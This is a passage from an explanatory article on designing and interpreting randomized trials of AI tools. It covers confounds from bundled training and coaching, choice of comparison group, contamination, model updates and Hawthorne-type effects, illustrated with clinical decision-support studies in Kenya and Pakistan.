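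The mix of versions also matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the result. In *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), Hernán and VanderWeele argue that when a treatment can be carried out in many ways, as "prevention of obesity" can, its effect depends on how common each version is in the population. Suppose a second authority buys the same programme for similar clinics, but only a randomly chosen quarter of them hold the training and the meetings. Average accuracy will be a quarter of 72% plus three quarters of 64%, which is 66%. The gain has halved from 12 points to 6, although the software is identical.

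One solution is to redefine the treatment as the whole bundle. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) accepts this in theory, but notes that researchers are often interested in a treatment they have already defined. It offers a method to calculate a range of possible effects when hidden versions of the treatment may have influenced the outcome. For the health authority, redefining the treatment works only if the announcement names the whole programme instead of the assistant.

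Researchers can also record which version each participant received. VanderWeele and Hernán show that they can then estimate the effect of a particular version if they can adjust for whatever influenced both the version and the outcome. But some participants must have received that version. Every treated clinic in the authority's trial got the training and the review as well as the assistant, so even perfect records wouldn't be enough to estimate the effect of the assistant alone.

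### Labels that change other beliefs

A treatment can also change beliefs that the researchers didn't mean to change. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines studies in which people read a short scenario with one detail varied at random. In its main example, respondents read about a country that is developing nuclear weapons and say whether they would support attacking it. Some read that the country is "a democracy" and others that it is "not a democracy". The researchers want to measure the effect of the country's political system, but respondents who read "a democracy" are also more likely to imagine a country in Europe, and that may be why they are reluctant to attack it.

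Let Z be the wording that respondent i receives and B the respondent's beliefs about background matters such as location. *Information equivalence* is the condition that

Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every respondent i

so that changing the wording leaves the background beliefs alone. If the condition fails, the difference between the groups is still a real effect of the wording, but it has no necessary relation to the effect of believing that the country is democratic. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed experiments of this type in political science and found that only 14% showed any awareness of the problem.

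They also predict which beliefs will shift. People know roughly which features go together in the real world and fill in the missing details accordingly. The factors that confound observational studies, such as trade, geography and culture, therefore also confound the randomized experiment. A survey that asks patients how much they would trust a hospital with an AI diagnostic assistant might well have this problem. Patients could infer that such a hospital is rich and modern, and trust it for those reasons.

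A *placebo test* can detect the problem. The researcher asks about a background matter that the treatment should not affect, such as the hospital's wealth before it bought the assistant, and checks whether the two groups give the same answers. Preventing the problem is harder. Dafoe and colleagues found that asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating background details evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not others. Scenarios in which chance decides who has the feature, such as hospitals getting the assistant by lottery, reduced the imbalance in background beliefs generally, but this design has problems of its own.

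The authority could run a placebo test in its clinics by asking staff in both groups whether they think anyone is monitoring their accuracy. If staff who have the assistant say yes more often, that belief is part of b.

### Why the standard analyses leave the bundle intact

Some participants never use what the lottery gave them. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares the groups as the lottery formed them, whether or not people used the treatment. In the notation of Dafoe and colleagues, it estimates

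ITT = E[Y(Z = 1) − Y(Z = 0)]

where Z is now the assignment and E stands for the average. This preserves the balance that randomization created. It gives the effect of being offered everything that came with assignment to the treated group, so it takes the bundle as it finds it.

The *complier average causal effect*, or CACE, is the effect of using the system among people who use it if assigned to it and not otherwise. If nobody in the comparison group has the system, the standard estimate is the ITT divided by the share of the treated group that used it. This calculation assumes that assignment affects the outcome only by getting people to use the system, an assumption called the *exclusion restriction*, which training and case review violate.

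The violation makes the complier estimate worse than the ITT. Suppose half of the treated clinics never open the assistant. All of them attend the training and hold the reviews, and the two halves are otherwise alike. The clinics that use the assistant reach 72% and the rest reach 67%, for an average of 69.5%. The ITT is 9.5 points. Dividing by 0.5 gives a complier effect of 19 points, although the assistant adds only 5. The other 14 points are the 7 that users gained from training and review, plus the 7 that non-users gained, which the calculation wrongly attributes to users.

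In general, if a share p of the treated clinics uses the assistant,

complier estimate = effect of the system given the rest + (effect of the rest alone) / p

With p at 10%, the estimate would be 5 + 70 = 75 points, which is impossible for clinics that started at 60%. If the comparison clinics had received the same training and review, the same analysis would have given an ITT of 2.5 points at 50% use and the correct complier estimate of 5 points.

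### When the whole bundle is the right thing to measure

A health authority that always intended to buy the software, the training and the meetings together may not care how much each contributed to the 12 points. The French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch defended this view in 1967. They distinguished *explanatory* trials, which test a hypothesis about how a treatment works, from *pragmatic* trials, which help someone choose between treatments. Merrick Zwarenstein's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* (James Lind Library, 2016) sets out their argument, which starts from a hypothetical cancer trial.

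Suppose a trial compares radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy preceded by 30 days of a drug that is supposed to make tumours more sensitive to radiation. In an explanatory trial, which tests whether the drug sensitizes tumours, both groups should start radiotherapy on day 31. Otherwise the groups would differ in the delay as well as the drug, and the delay would be a confound. In a pragmatic trial, which aims to decide how to treat patients, the group that doesn't get the drug should start radiotherapy at once, because no doctor would make a patient wait 30 days for nothing. The delay in the drug group is then part of the treatment being compared.

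A study's *estimand* is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. For the clinics, an explanatory estimand is 72 − 67, the effect of the assistant when both groups have the training and review. The pragmatic estimand is 72 − 60, the effect of the programme compared with carrying on as before. Both are legitimate, and most real trials fall somewhere between the explanatory and pragmatic attitudes.

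Pragmatic trials can be very useful. Zwarenstein describes an Italian trial from 1986 of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in 11,806 people with heart attacks. Nobody was blinded, and the control patients got whatever their hospital usually provided. After 21 days, 10.7% of the patients who received the drug had died, against 13% of the control patients. A smaller, placebo-controlled trial that closely examined the drug's mechanism found no significant difference in deaths and was of little help to doctors.

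A pragmatic trial cannot support a claim about which part of a treatment causes its effect. In 1780 Franz Mesmer proposed a trial of "animal magnetism", the force with which he said he healed people. He would treat one group of patients, orthodox doctors would treat a similar group, and everyone would know who had treated whom. His patients might well have done better because he was persuasive. The French royal commission instead ran blinded tests for the force and found no evidence that it existed. An AI company makes Mesmer's mistake when it reports the effect of a whole programme as the effect of its model, even if customers benefit from the programme.

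Under the pragmatic attitude, context counts as part of the treatment only if it will also be present when people use the treatment in ordinary life. A researcher's weekly calls to ask the treated clinics how they are getting on will not be part of ordinary use, so they do not belong in a pragmatic estimand either. Zwarenstein notes that pragmatic trials keep follow-up unobtrusive for this reason.

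A practical decision may also concern only part of the bundle. In the clinic example, training and review alone would produce 7 of the 12 points, possibly at a much lower cost. A trial that compares the full programme with nothing cannot show how much those parts achieve on their own. The effect of the whole bundle is the right estimand when the choice is between all of it and none, clinics will get it in much the same form as in the trial, and the report names everything in it.

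### What the comparison group uses instead

The other half of the contrast is Y(0,0), and "carrying on as before" can mean many things. Much of what is known about how AI trials handle this comes from interviews by Paskov and colleagues. They invited 53 researchers, found through a literature search and other interviewees' recommendations, and 16 took part. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two people independently coded each transcript for themes. Fourteen of the 16 worked at institutions in the United States, and only one for an AI company. Three of the studies they discussed will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons, so the interviews cover experience that is hard to find elsewhere. They show which problems researchers run into, but not how often those problems occur or how much they distort results.

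The interviewees described widely varying comparison conditions. Some studies allowed the comparison group only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others provided human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocompletion and other editing aids long before GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to those aids. The choice of comparison can matter as much as the quality of the system. Suppose the clinicians who scored 60% in the clinic example had a search engine and a reference website. The assistant alone, at 64%, then adds 4 points. The same assistant would add 9 points if the comparison group had only textbooks and scored 55%, and 1 point if it had an older decision support system and scored 63%.

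A "no AI" baseline is hard to define. The same interviewee observed that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it. Search engines rank results with machine learning and may place a generated answer above them. Patient record software may contain predictive features that its users never think of as AI. A researcher who bans "AI tools" has to decide which of these to switch off, and participants may interpret the ban differently.

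A strict ban causes a further problem once AI is part of ordinary work. If most clinicians already consult a chatbot about difficult cases, forbidding it puts the comparison group below its usual standard, and the trial measures how much worse clinicians do without their usual tools. That is a reasonable estimand for a study of what AI contributes to medicine, but it would mislead a hospital considering a new product, since its staff will keep using chatbots if it doesn't buy. The hospital needs a comparison with current practice, including chatbots. The product might add almost nothing to that even if AI in general helps a great deal.

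Trials that inform decisions about releasing a model face the same choice. A comparison with internet search measures how much language models help an attacker in total, while a comparison with models that are already available measures what one more release would add. One interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves so gradually that nobody notices how far it has moved. If each of five successive models adds 3 points to what its predecessor made possible, every release looks minor, yet attackers have gained 15 points. A developer that reports only the increment can therefore be accurate every time and still leave out the total, which matters most to a government.

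Interviewees suggested that every study state which technology or workflow the system replaces, which would take almost no effort. They also suggested that researchers in each field agree on standard comparison conditions. This would make results easier to compare, though the conditions would need regular revision as ordinary tools change.

### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

*Contamination* occurs when people in the comparison group use the tested system or one like it. Control patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug, but as one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, participants with internet access can easily cheat with a language model. *Spillover* occurs indirectly, when a participant with the system passes on an answer or a useful technique to someone without it.

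The effect on the result is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose both groups have the training and review, and any AI system that comparison staff find for themselves is as good as the assistant. Then

measured difference = (share of treated group using AI − share of comparison group using AI) × effect of the system

If all the treated staff use the assistant and 30% of the comparison staff use a chatbot that helps as much, the measured difference will average 3.5 points instead of the assistant's full effect of 5. The trial would need about twice as many participants to detect the smaller difference, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. Without them, it might show no significant effect because some of the comparison staff used chatbots, even though the assistant helps.

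In a trial with unequal bundles, contamination can leave a gain that the AI did not cause. Suppose everyone in the authority's comparison clinics uses a chatbot as good as the assistant. Those clinics reach 64% and the treated clinics reach 72%, a gain of 8 points. Both groups now have equivalent AI, so the whole gain comes from the training and review, but the authority would still announce that its assistant had improved diagnosis.

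The interviewees' remedies include blocking websites, handing out restricted laptops, recruiting the groups in different places, monitoring the comparison group, and offering an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit without penalty that they used AI. Strong incentives for good performance make the problem worse because they also give participants a reason to cheat. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomizing whole groups if people within them are likely to share what they learn. The health authority did this by randomizing clinics, although a doctor who works at two of them could still carry habits from one to the other.

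Another of their suggestions, removing violators from the study, is risky. People who break the rules may be the ones who found the cases hardest or who are keenest on technology, and without them the comparison group is no longer a random sample. Zwarenstein describes a trial of the drug anturane after heart attacks. The results submitted to the American drug regulator left out some patients, and when a reanalysis included them, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use participants' admissions of rule-breaking to estimate contamination. In the example with equal training, dividing 3.5 by 0.7 recovers the 5 points. This is the complier calculation again, so it works only if the groups differ solely in their access to AI.

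### Systems that change during the study

*Treatment fidelity* is how closely the treatment people receive matches the one the researchers planned. Training and meetings usually fall short of the plan because some sites skip them. An AI system can change without any action by the site, because its provider may alter the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the tools it can use, often without notice.

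One interviewee was designing a cybersecurity experiment with publicly available models that could run code and install software packages. By the time of the interview, the same model was refusing many more requests, and the researchers could no longer access the earlier version. Such a change could determine the result of a study of whether AI helps attackers. Participants might fail because the model lacks the ability or because a new filter stops it from helping, and bypassing the filter would remove only the second obstacle.

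How much an update during a trial undermines the results depends on which participants experience it. Paskov and colleagues argue that if an update reaches all treated participants at the same point in their work, the comparison between groups can remain sound, but the trial now estimates the effect of a changing system over a particular period. For example, if the assistant adds 5 points in the first half of a study and 1 point after an update, the trial's estimate is 3 points, which is not the effect of either version. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, the treatment also differs between participants. Researchers can look for this by comparing treated and comparison participants from the same weeks, provided the trial ran both groups at once. Scheduling the groups at different times, one suggested way to prevent contamination, makes that check impossible.

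The remedy for updates during a study is to pin the version, which means using exactly the same model and settings throughout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this, and some of the researchers interviewed want providers to guarantee stable versions and label every change. Researchers need the provider's cooperation because they can't stop updates to a commercial chatbot that they use through its ordinary website.

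Pinning the system to one version suits an explanatory trial better than a pragmatic one. A hospital that subscribes to an assistant will get every update, so the live service may be closer than a frozen copy to what the hospital is buying. A study of the live service should log the version and settings behind each answer, so that researchers can at least see when the system changed and whether the difference between the groups changed at the same time.

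## Training that comes with the system

The clinics that received the health authority's assistant also received two hours of training. Staff could have learned at least four things from the training, and the effects of some of them should not be attributed to the assistant.

| What staff gain | Example | Useful without the assistant? | Place in a claim about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with the tool | Describing a case fully, spotting invented facts | Hardly | Part of it, if the report mentions the training |
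| Knowledge of the subject | A refresher on the causes of chest pain | Yes | Confound |
| Practice on tasks like the test | Working through written cases with model answers | Yes, at least on the test | Confound |
| A signal from management | The director announces that accuracy now matters | Yes | Confound, unless ordinary buyers would send it too |

The third column is used to classify each part of the training. Anything that would help a clinician who has no assistant can raise the treated group's score by itself, so its effect belongs with the rest of the bundle, not with the system. Knowing how to present a case to the assistant is almost useless without the assistant, so an evaluator can fairly count the gain from that skill as part of the system's effect on trained users.

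Subject knowledge and practice are both confounds, but practice is the more misleading of the two. A refresher on chest pain may help patients for years, whereas familiarity with the format of the test cases may help nobody after the test. (Extra lessons for pupils cause similar trouble in trials of AI tutors.)

Real courses mix training in how to use the tool with training that could improve people's work without it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a trial in Pakistan, every participant had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Prompt writing is a skill with the tool, but a doctor who learns to check a model's diagnosis against the evidence may start to check their own diagnoses the same way, and would then do better even without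 AI.

### Two opposite errors

Let m be the number of points an assistant would add for a fully skilled user, u the share of that potential that actual users manage to draw out, and k the number of points that the training adds without the assistant. If only the treated group has the training, then

measured difference = k + u × m

Suppose that m is 10 points, that training raises u from 0.2 to 0.8, and that k is 3. A trial that trains only the treated group will measure 3 + 8 = 11 points, of which the assistant contributes 8. A trial that trains nobody will measure 2. Detecting 2 points takes 16 times as many participants as detecting 8, so a trial of untrained users sized to detect 8 points would probably find no significant effect, and a reader might conclude that the assistant is useless.

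One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed, who worked at an AI company, expected little benefit for people who had never used generative AI. The same people might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. On this view, u can be close to zero even for a capable system, and a null result may reflect the participants' inexperience more than the model's limits.

### Coaching in the Nairobi clinics

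A study of AI Consult, a tool used in primary care clinics in Nairobi, shows how training and coaching can become part of a treatment. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, developed the tool using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout in 15 clinics, where a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic got the tool. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and OpenAI funded it and helped to analyse it. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool or the study rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues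 without it.

During an induction period of about a month, clinicians given the tool had some initial training, but nobody pressed them to use it. At first they left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. The software ran silently for this comparison group, so Penda knew which alerts they would have received. From March, Penda appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. It also sent each clinician in the AI group their own rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among peers. The AI group's rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%.

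| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Induction, initial training only | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues treat the difference between the periods as evidence that the coaching worked. The coaching probably did get clinicians to act on the alerts, since the drop from about 40% to 20% is large and the comparison group had no similar drop. The evidence that it reduced errors is weaker, because during the induction period Penda also rewrote the prompts and fixed a delay that had kept advice from arriving in time, and clinicians gained a month of practice. It is also uncertain how much the effect on errors changed. If the two periods are treated as independent, the published confidence intervals imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the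 change in the effect on treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnostic errors. Only the change for history-taking is below the usual threshold of 0.05, at about 0.04, and for investigations the effect shrank slightly.

The larger problem is with the comparison between groups, because Penda directed the individual coaching and the rankings at clinicians who had the tool. Some of the coaching was about using the tool, such as how to respond to an alert. But coaches also got clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards. That habit could improve a record without any AI, and the physicians who rated the visits saw only the record. The rankings also made clinicians aware that management was watching. Over the study, the share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. Korom and colleagues infer that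 clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid mistakes before it pointed them out. That may be right, but coaching and rankings would produce the same decline.

Korom and colleagues state in their abstract that the results required active deployment, and OpenAI lists a capable model as only one of three factors behind them. The 13% is a sound estimate for a clinic network that plans to do everything Penda did, but it doesn't isolate GPT-4o's contribution. Penda could have come closer to estimating that contribution by giving the comparison clinicians champions, rankings and coaching on their notes, since the silent alerts supplied the necessary data. Even then, rankings calculated from the model's judgements would have passed on a little of the system's advice.

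### A later trial without the incentives

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomized trial of an almost identical version in the same network. The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, the practitioners who provide most primary care in Kenya. This time the clinical officers had no additional incentives to use the tool, and nobody enforced its use. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial found no significant effect.

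A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of them and partly followed it in another 57.3%. The panel considered about 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and judged the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians apparently did not use much of the useful advice, as one would expect if a low u were making the system look less valuable than it is.

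Coaching may not explain why the two studies' results differed, because the studies had different main outcomes. The first counted errors in records, and the second counted treatment failures among patients. In the first study, the share of patients who said they did not feel better was not significantly different either (3.8% with AI Consult, against 4.3% without). In the second, records improved even without the incentives, and the odds that a record contained an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. The second trial was also designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

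Clinicians in the second trial may already have been trained, even though there was no new campaign. The trial began four days after the first study's data ended, in a network with little more than a hundred clinicians, so many of them probably took part in both. Some members of the new comparison group may therefore have spent the previous months learning from AI Consult. Together, the studies suggest that the tool improves what clinicians write and decide even without a campaign to promote it, but they don't measure how much the coaching contributed.

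### Training everyone before the draw

A trial in Pakistan removed training as a confound by training every participant. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), 60 physicians learned to use language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to conventional resources with or without GPT-4o. The physicians had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. The trial's public registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*) specified at least 10 hours of training, and LUMS reports 20.

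The 58 physicians who finished scored 71.4% on average with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Differences in training cannot explain this gap, because both groups took the same course. In the clinic example, the equivalent comparison is 72% with 67%, rather than 72% with 60%.

The researchers also conclude that their result shows a critical need for AI education. The trial provides no evidence for that, because all its physicians were trained. GPT-4o might have added 27 points or 5 for people who had never seen a chatbot.

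The argument for training therefore depends on a comparison with other trials, mainly one by Goh and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 50 physicians in that trial had a median score of 76% on complex cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have gained so little because they wrote poor prompts, and because they tended to stick to first impressions and dismiss correct suggestions. The review notes that the trial did not test these explanations.

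The scores are at least as consistent with GPT-4o having more room to help in Pakistan as with training having caused the larger effect there. The trained physicians with AI scored 71.4%, slightly below the assisted physicians in the earlier trial. If training explained the larger effect, one would expect them to have scored higher. The comparison groups differed much more, scoring 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in the earlier trial. However, the scores are not on a common scale, because the trials used different physicians, cases and models, and one reports means and the other medians.

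Even with training, the physicians did not draw out everything the model could do. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, although LUMS reports that physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, often because it had missed a warning sign or some context.

To learn what training adds, researchers need a group that has the system but not the training. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues included such a group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, work quality was about 38% higher with GPT-4 alone than without AI, and about 43% higher with GPT-4 and the overview. The researchers designed another task, a business problem,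 so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants without AI solved it 84.5% of the time, those with GPT-4 alone about 70%, and those who also had the overview about 60%.

The overview helped a little where the model was strong and may have done harm where it was weak, perhaps because it encouraged people to rely on the model. Training in a tool does not always raise u. The experiment had no group that got the overview without GPT-4, and it hardly needed one, since advice on prompting is of little use to people without a model. The health authority could not leave out the equivalent group, because its training might also have taught staff about diagnosis.

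### When a null result may be about the users

Users' skill with the system matters most when a trial finds no effect and the result bears on safety. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether language models help novices with biology lab work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with language models or a group with only the internet, and followed them for eight weeks. The models showed some signs of helping with individual steps but had no significant effect on success across the core tasks combined. The result surprised many experts because models had already begun to outscore specialists on written biology tests.

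In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers argues that such a trial measures the model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and that many participants may have been slow to learn. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a model that can interpret images might have helped them find out what had gone wrong.

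This is a plausible explanation, but the trial does not establish it. Eight weeks is a long time to get used to a chatbot, and the post itself says that more data would be needed to know whether uploading images helps. Comparing the participants who did so with those who did not would not settle the matter, because the more resourceful novices might both upload images and succeed for other reasons. Another possibility is that written tests overstate how much a model's knowledge helps with practical work. The researcher still thinks that the result should lower estimates of the risk from the models of that time. (Experience with the tool is also in dispute in METR's own trial with software developers.)

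A direct test would randomly assign half of the participants with access to language models to take a thorough course in using them. If the trained participants did no better than the others, a lack of the skills taught in the course would probably not explain the null result. If they did much better, the original finding would still hold for novices as they were in 2025, but not for novices who had learned to use the models well.

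### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to control for subject knowledge is to teach the subject to both groups. The authority could give every clinic the refresher on chest pain and only the treated clinics the lesson on prompting. This costs more and slightly changes the question, because the result then applies to recently trained clinicians, who may make fewer of the mistakes that the assistant would have caught.

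A stricter control is to give the comparison group equal training on its own tools. While the treated clinics learn to use the assistant, the comparison clinics spend two hours learning to search medical databases and reference sites. Both groups then lose the same amount of working time and get much the same message from management. But the training makes the comparison clinics better than ordinary clinics, so the trial will understate what a hospital would gain over its present practice. The two courses are also hard to match, since a lesson on searching the literature may teach more medicine than a lesson on prompting.

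Teaching everyone to use the AI system, as in the Pakistan trial, makes the groups' courses identical. But the comparison group then spends hours learning a tool that it isn't allowed to use in the test. This may discourage some participants and lower their scores, which would inflate the system's measured effect. In a longer trial, they could also break the rules by using a chatbot on their phones, and the course would have taught them to use it well.

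Researchers can avoid separate groups by comparing each person's work before and after the system's advice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians, who saw the same patients, assessed both versions without knowing which was which. The same person wrote both plans with the same training, so training cannot explain the difference between them. But the revised plan also benefits from a second look, and a health worker who expects feedback may take less care over the first draft.

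None of these designs shows how the effect depends on skill, which researchers would have to measure before assignment. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), a trial with 92 physicians, recorded how often participants had used GPT models. Each group of 46 had 11 frequent users, so a difference in that number could not explain the result. Frequency of use is an imperfect measure of skill, since someone can use a chatbot often without using it well. A short practical test would be better, although it also gives participants practice and a hint about the study's purpose.

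The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several uses for such a measure. One is to *stratify*, which means to randomize experienced and inexperienced users separately so that each study group gets the same mix. Stratifying takes little effort, but learning whether the system helps experienced users more takes a large study. If the two kinds of user are equally numerous, detecting a difference between the system's effects on them takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size, and few human uplift studies are that large. Recruiting only skilled users requires fewer participants, but the conclusion then covers only skilled users. Interviewees also proposed adjusting for skill in the analysis. This is safe only if researchers measure skill before the training, because adjusting for skill that the training produced would remove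 part of the effect under study.

Developers can also change the system so that it takes less skill to use. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that weak prompting explained the disappointing result with GPT-4, and tests a customised version with built-in instructions to collaborate with the clinician. This builds part of the user's skill into the product, so buyers get it without paying for a course. An evaluator should name the customised system as the treatment, since the result may not hold for the ordinary chatbot.

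### Whether the trained user is the realistic one

A hospital manager may see no need to separate the system's effect from that of training. No sensible hospital would install a diagnostic assistant without showing staff how to use it. A trial with untrained users therefore measures a situation that should never arise, and a trial that removes the benefits of training leaves out something patients would get.

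This objection is right about skill with the tool, but the amount of training users receive can vary widely. Twenty hours of teaching is a lot for a working physician, and many hospitals that buy an assistant will offer an hour and a video. The two Nairobi research teams differ on which conditions are realistic. Korom and colleagues regard champions, coaching and rankings as necessary for success, while Agweyu and colleagues left out extra incentives and argue that this reflects routine care. A hospital should look for the trial whose training resembles what it will provide, and include the cost of that training in the price of the system.

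Which users are realistic to test also depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. Most people who consult a public chatbot about their health have had no training. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that, in decisions about releasing a model, people confuse how well users do with AI now with how well they would do after several years of getting better at using it. A trial with today's novices measures only the former, and a government worried about misuse may care more about the latter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers specify whether their target users are new to AI or experienced with it, and limit their claims accordingly.

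The objection fails for subject knowledge, practice and pressure from management, even when every buyer would provide them, because a hospital can provide them without buying any software. If it has twenty hours of staff time available, it could use them all for training staff in diagnosis rather than prompting.

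## Attention, expectation and novelty

Staff at the treated clinics knew that they had something new that other clinics lacked, and that someone would compare the results. Trainers visited them and later returned to ask how they were getting on. Such knowledge and attention can change how carefully people work and how highly they rate their work afterwards, even though neither teaches them any medicine.

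| Mechanism | What it could look like in the clinic trial | Effect on the measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Being observed | Treated staff check their diagnoses twice because someone will look at them | Too large, unless both groups feel watched |
| Contact with researchers | A visitor encourages staff and sorts out small problems | Too large |
| Participants' expectations | Staff trust the assistant and put more effort into hard cases | Too large, or too small if they expect it to get in the way |
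| Researchers' expectations | A trainer gives the treated clinics more help without noticing | Too large |
| Novelty | Staff enjoy the new tool for a few weeks | Too large at first |
| Disruption | The new tool upsets a routine that worked | Too small at first |
| Rivalry | Comparison clinics try to beat the machine | Too small |
| Discouragement | Comparison clinics stop trying | Too large |

Observing both groups equally does not always solve the problem. Suppose clinicians who are being observed catch some of the mistakes the assistant would otherwise have caught. Accuracy without the assistant rises from 60% to 65%, and accuracy with it rises from 64% to 67%. The measured gain is then 2 percentage points, although the assistant would add 4 in a clinic that nobody is studying.

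### What happened at Hawthorne

The *Hawthorne effect* is a change in behaviour caused by being studied or attended to. It is named after a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where researchers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. In the textbook account, output rose when they brightened the lights and again when they dimmed them, which is taken to show that the attention was responsible.

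For decades hardly anyone could check this, because the lighting data seemed to be lost. The economists Steven Levitt and John List found the data and published a reanalysis in 2011, which did not show the famous pattern. The original researchers had changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed. Output rose on the Mondays after a change, but it also rose on Mondays in weeks without one. Levitt and List found only weak signs of a subtler effect, with output somewhat higher during the experiments and more responsive to changes in artificial light than to changes in daylight.

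A later Hawthorne experiment followed five women who assembled telephone relays in a separate room. Their output rose over several years, but they also got rest breaks and a pay scheme tied to the output of their small group, and the researchers replaced two of the five. As in the health authority's bundle, attention was only one of several changes.

The Hawthorne data are therefore poor evidence for the effect named after them, though the effect may still exist. In 2014, Jim McCambridge and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of how taking part in research changes behaviour. Most found some effect, but the results varied too much to give a general figure. An evaluator therefore can't subtract a standard "Hawthorne correction" from a result and has to account for the effect of being observed when designing the study.

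Many AI systems log what their users do, so using them often means being observed. If staff at any hospital that buys the assistant will know that their managers can read the logs, the extra care they take as a result belongs in an estimate of what the purchase would achieve, but not in an estimate of how good the assistant's suggestions are.

### Contact and the researchers' own hopes

A researcher who phones the treated clinics every week reminds staff to use the assistant, solves their small problems and shows that somebody cares about the outcome. The authority could make the same number of calls to the comparison clinics and ask about their difficult cases instead. The extra calls would cost little and remove most of the imbalance in attention. Contact is harder to match when the attention comes from the system itself, as with a chatbot for people with depression.

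Researchers' expectations are harder to equalize because researchers may not notice how they act on them. In a 1963 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave psychology students ordinary rats and told some that theirs came from a strain bred to be good at mazes. The supposedly bright rats learned faster. The students may have handled them more gently or judged their runs more generously, and either would be enough to mislead an evaluator. In an AI trial, the person running the sessions might give an extra hint to a participant who gets stuck while using the system, or end a failing session early. Written scripts, automated instructions and session staff who do not know what result the researchers hope for can all reduce this bias.

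### Novelty, disruption and the group that lost the draw

Novelty and disruption both fade, so their effect on the result depends on how long the trial lasts. If the assistant adds 5 points once staff are used to it, and novelty adds another 4 points in the first month, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and nothing after that, the average gain will be about 7.3 points in a three-month trial and 5.6 in a twelve-month trial. If disruption instead subtracts the same amounts, the averages will be about 2.7 and 4.4 points. Researchers can plot the gain month by month without collecting more data if the trial recorded dates. A gain that shrinks steadily suggests novelty, while one that grows suggests disruption or learning. In the first Nairobi study, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were larger after the induction month, so novelty is unlikely to have produced most of them, although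 coaching complicates the comparison.

Novelty seems to affect opinions in particular. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with two touch devices in which people's ratings of attractiveness and pleasure depended largely on how new the device seemed to them. A satisfaction survey taken in the first week of a trial is therefore weak evidence about the system.

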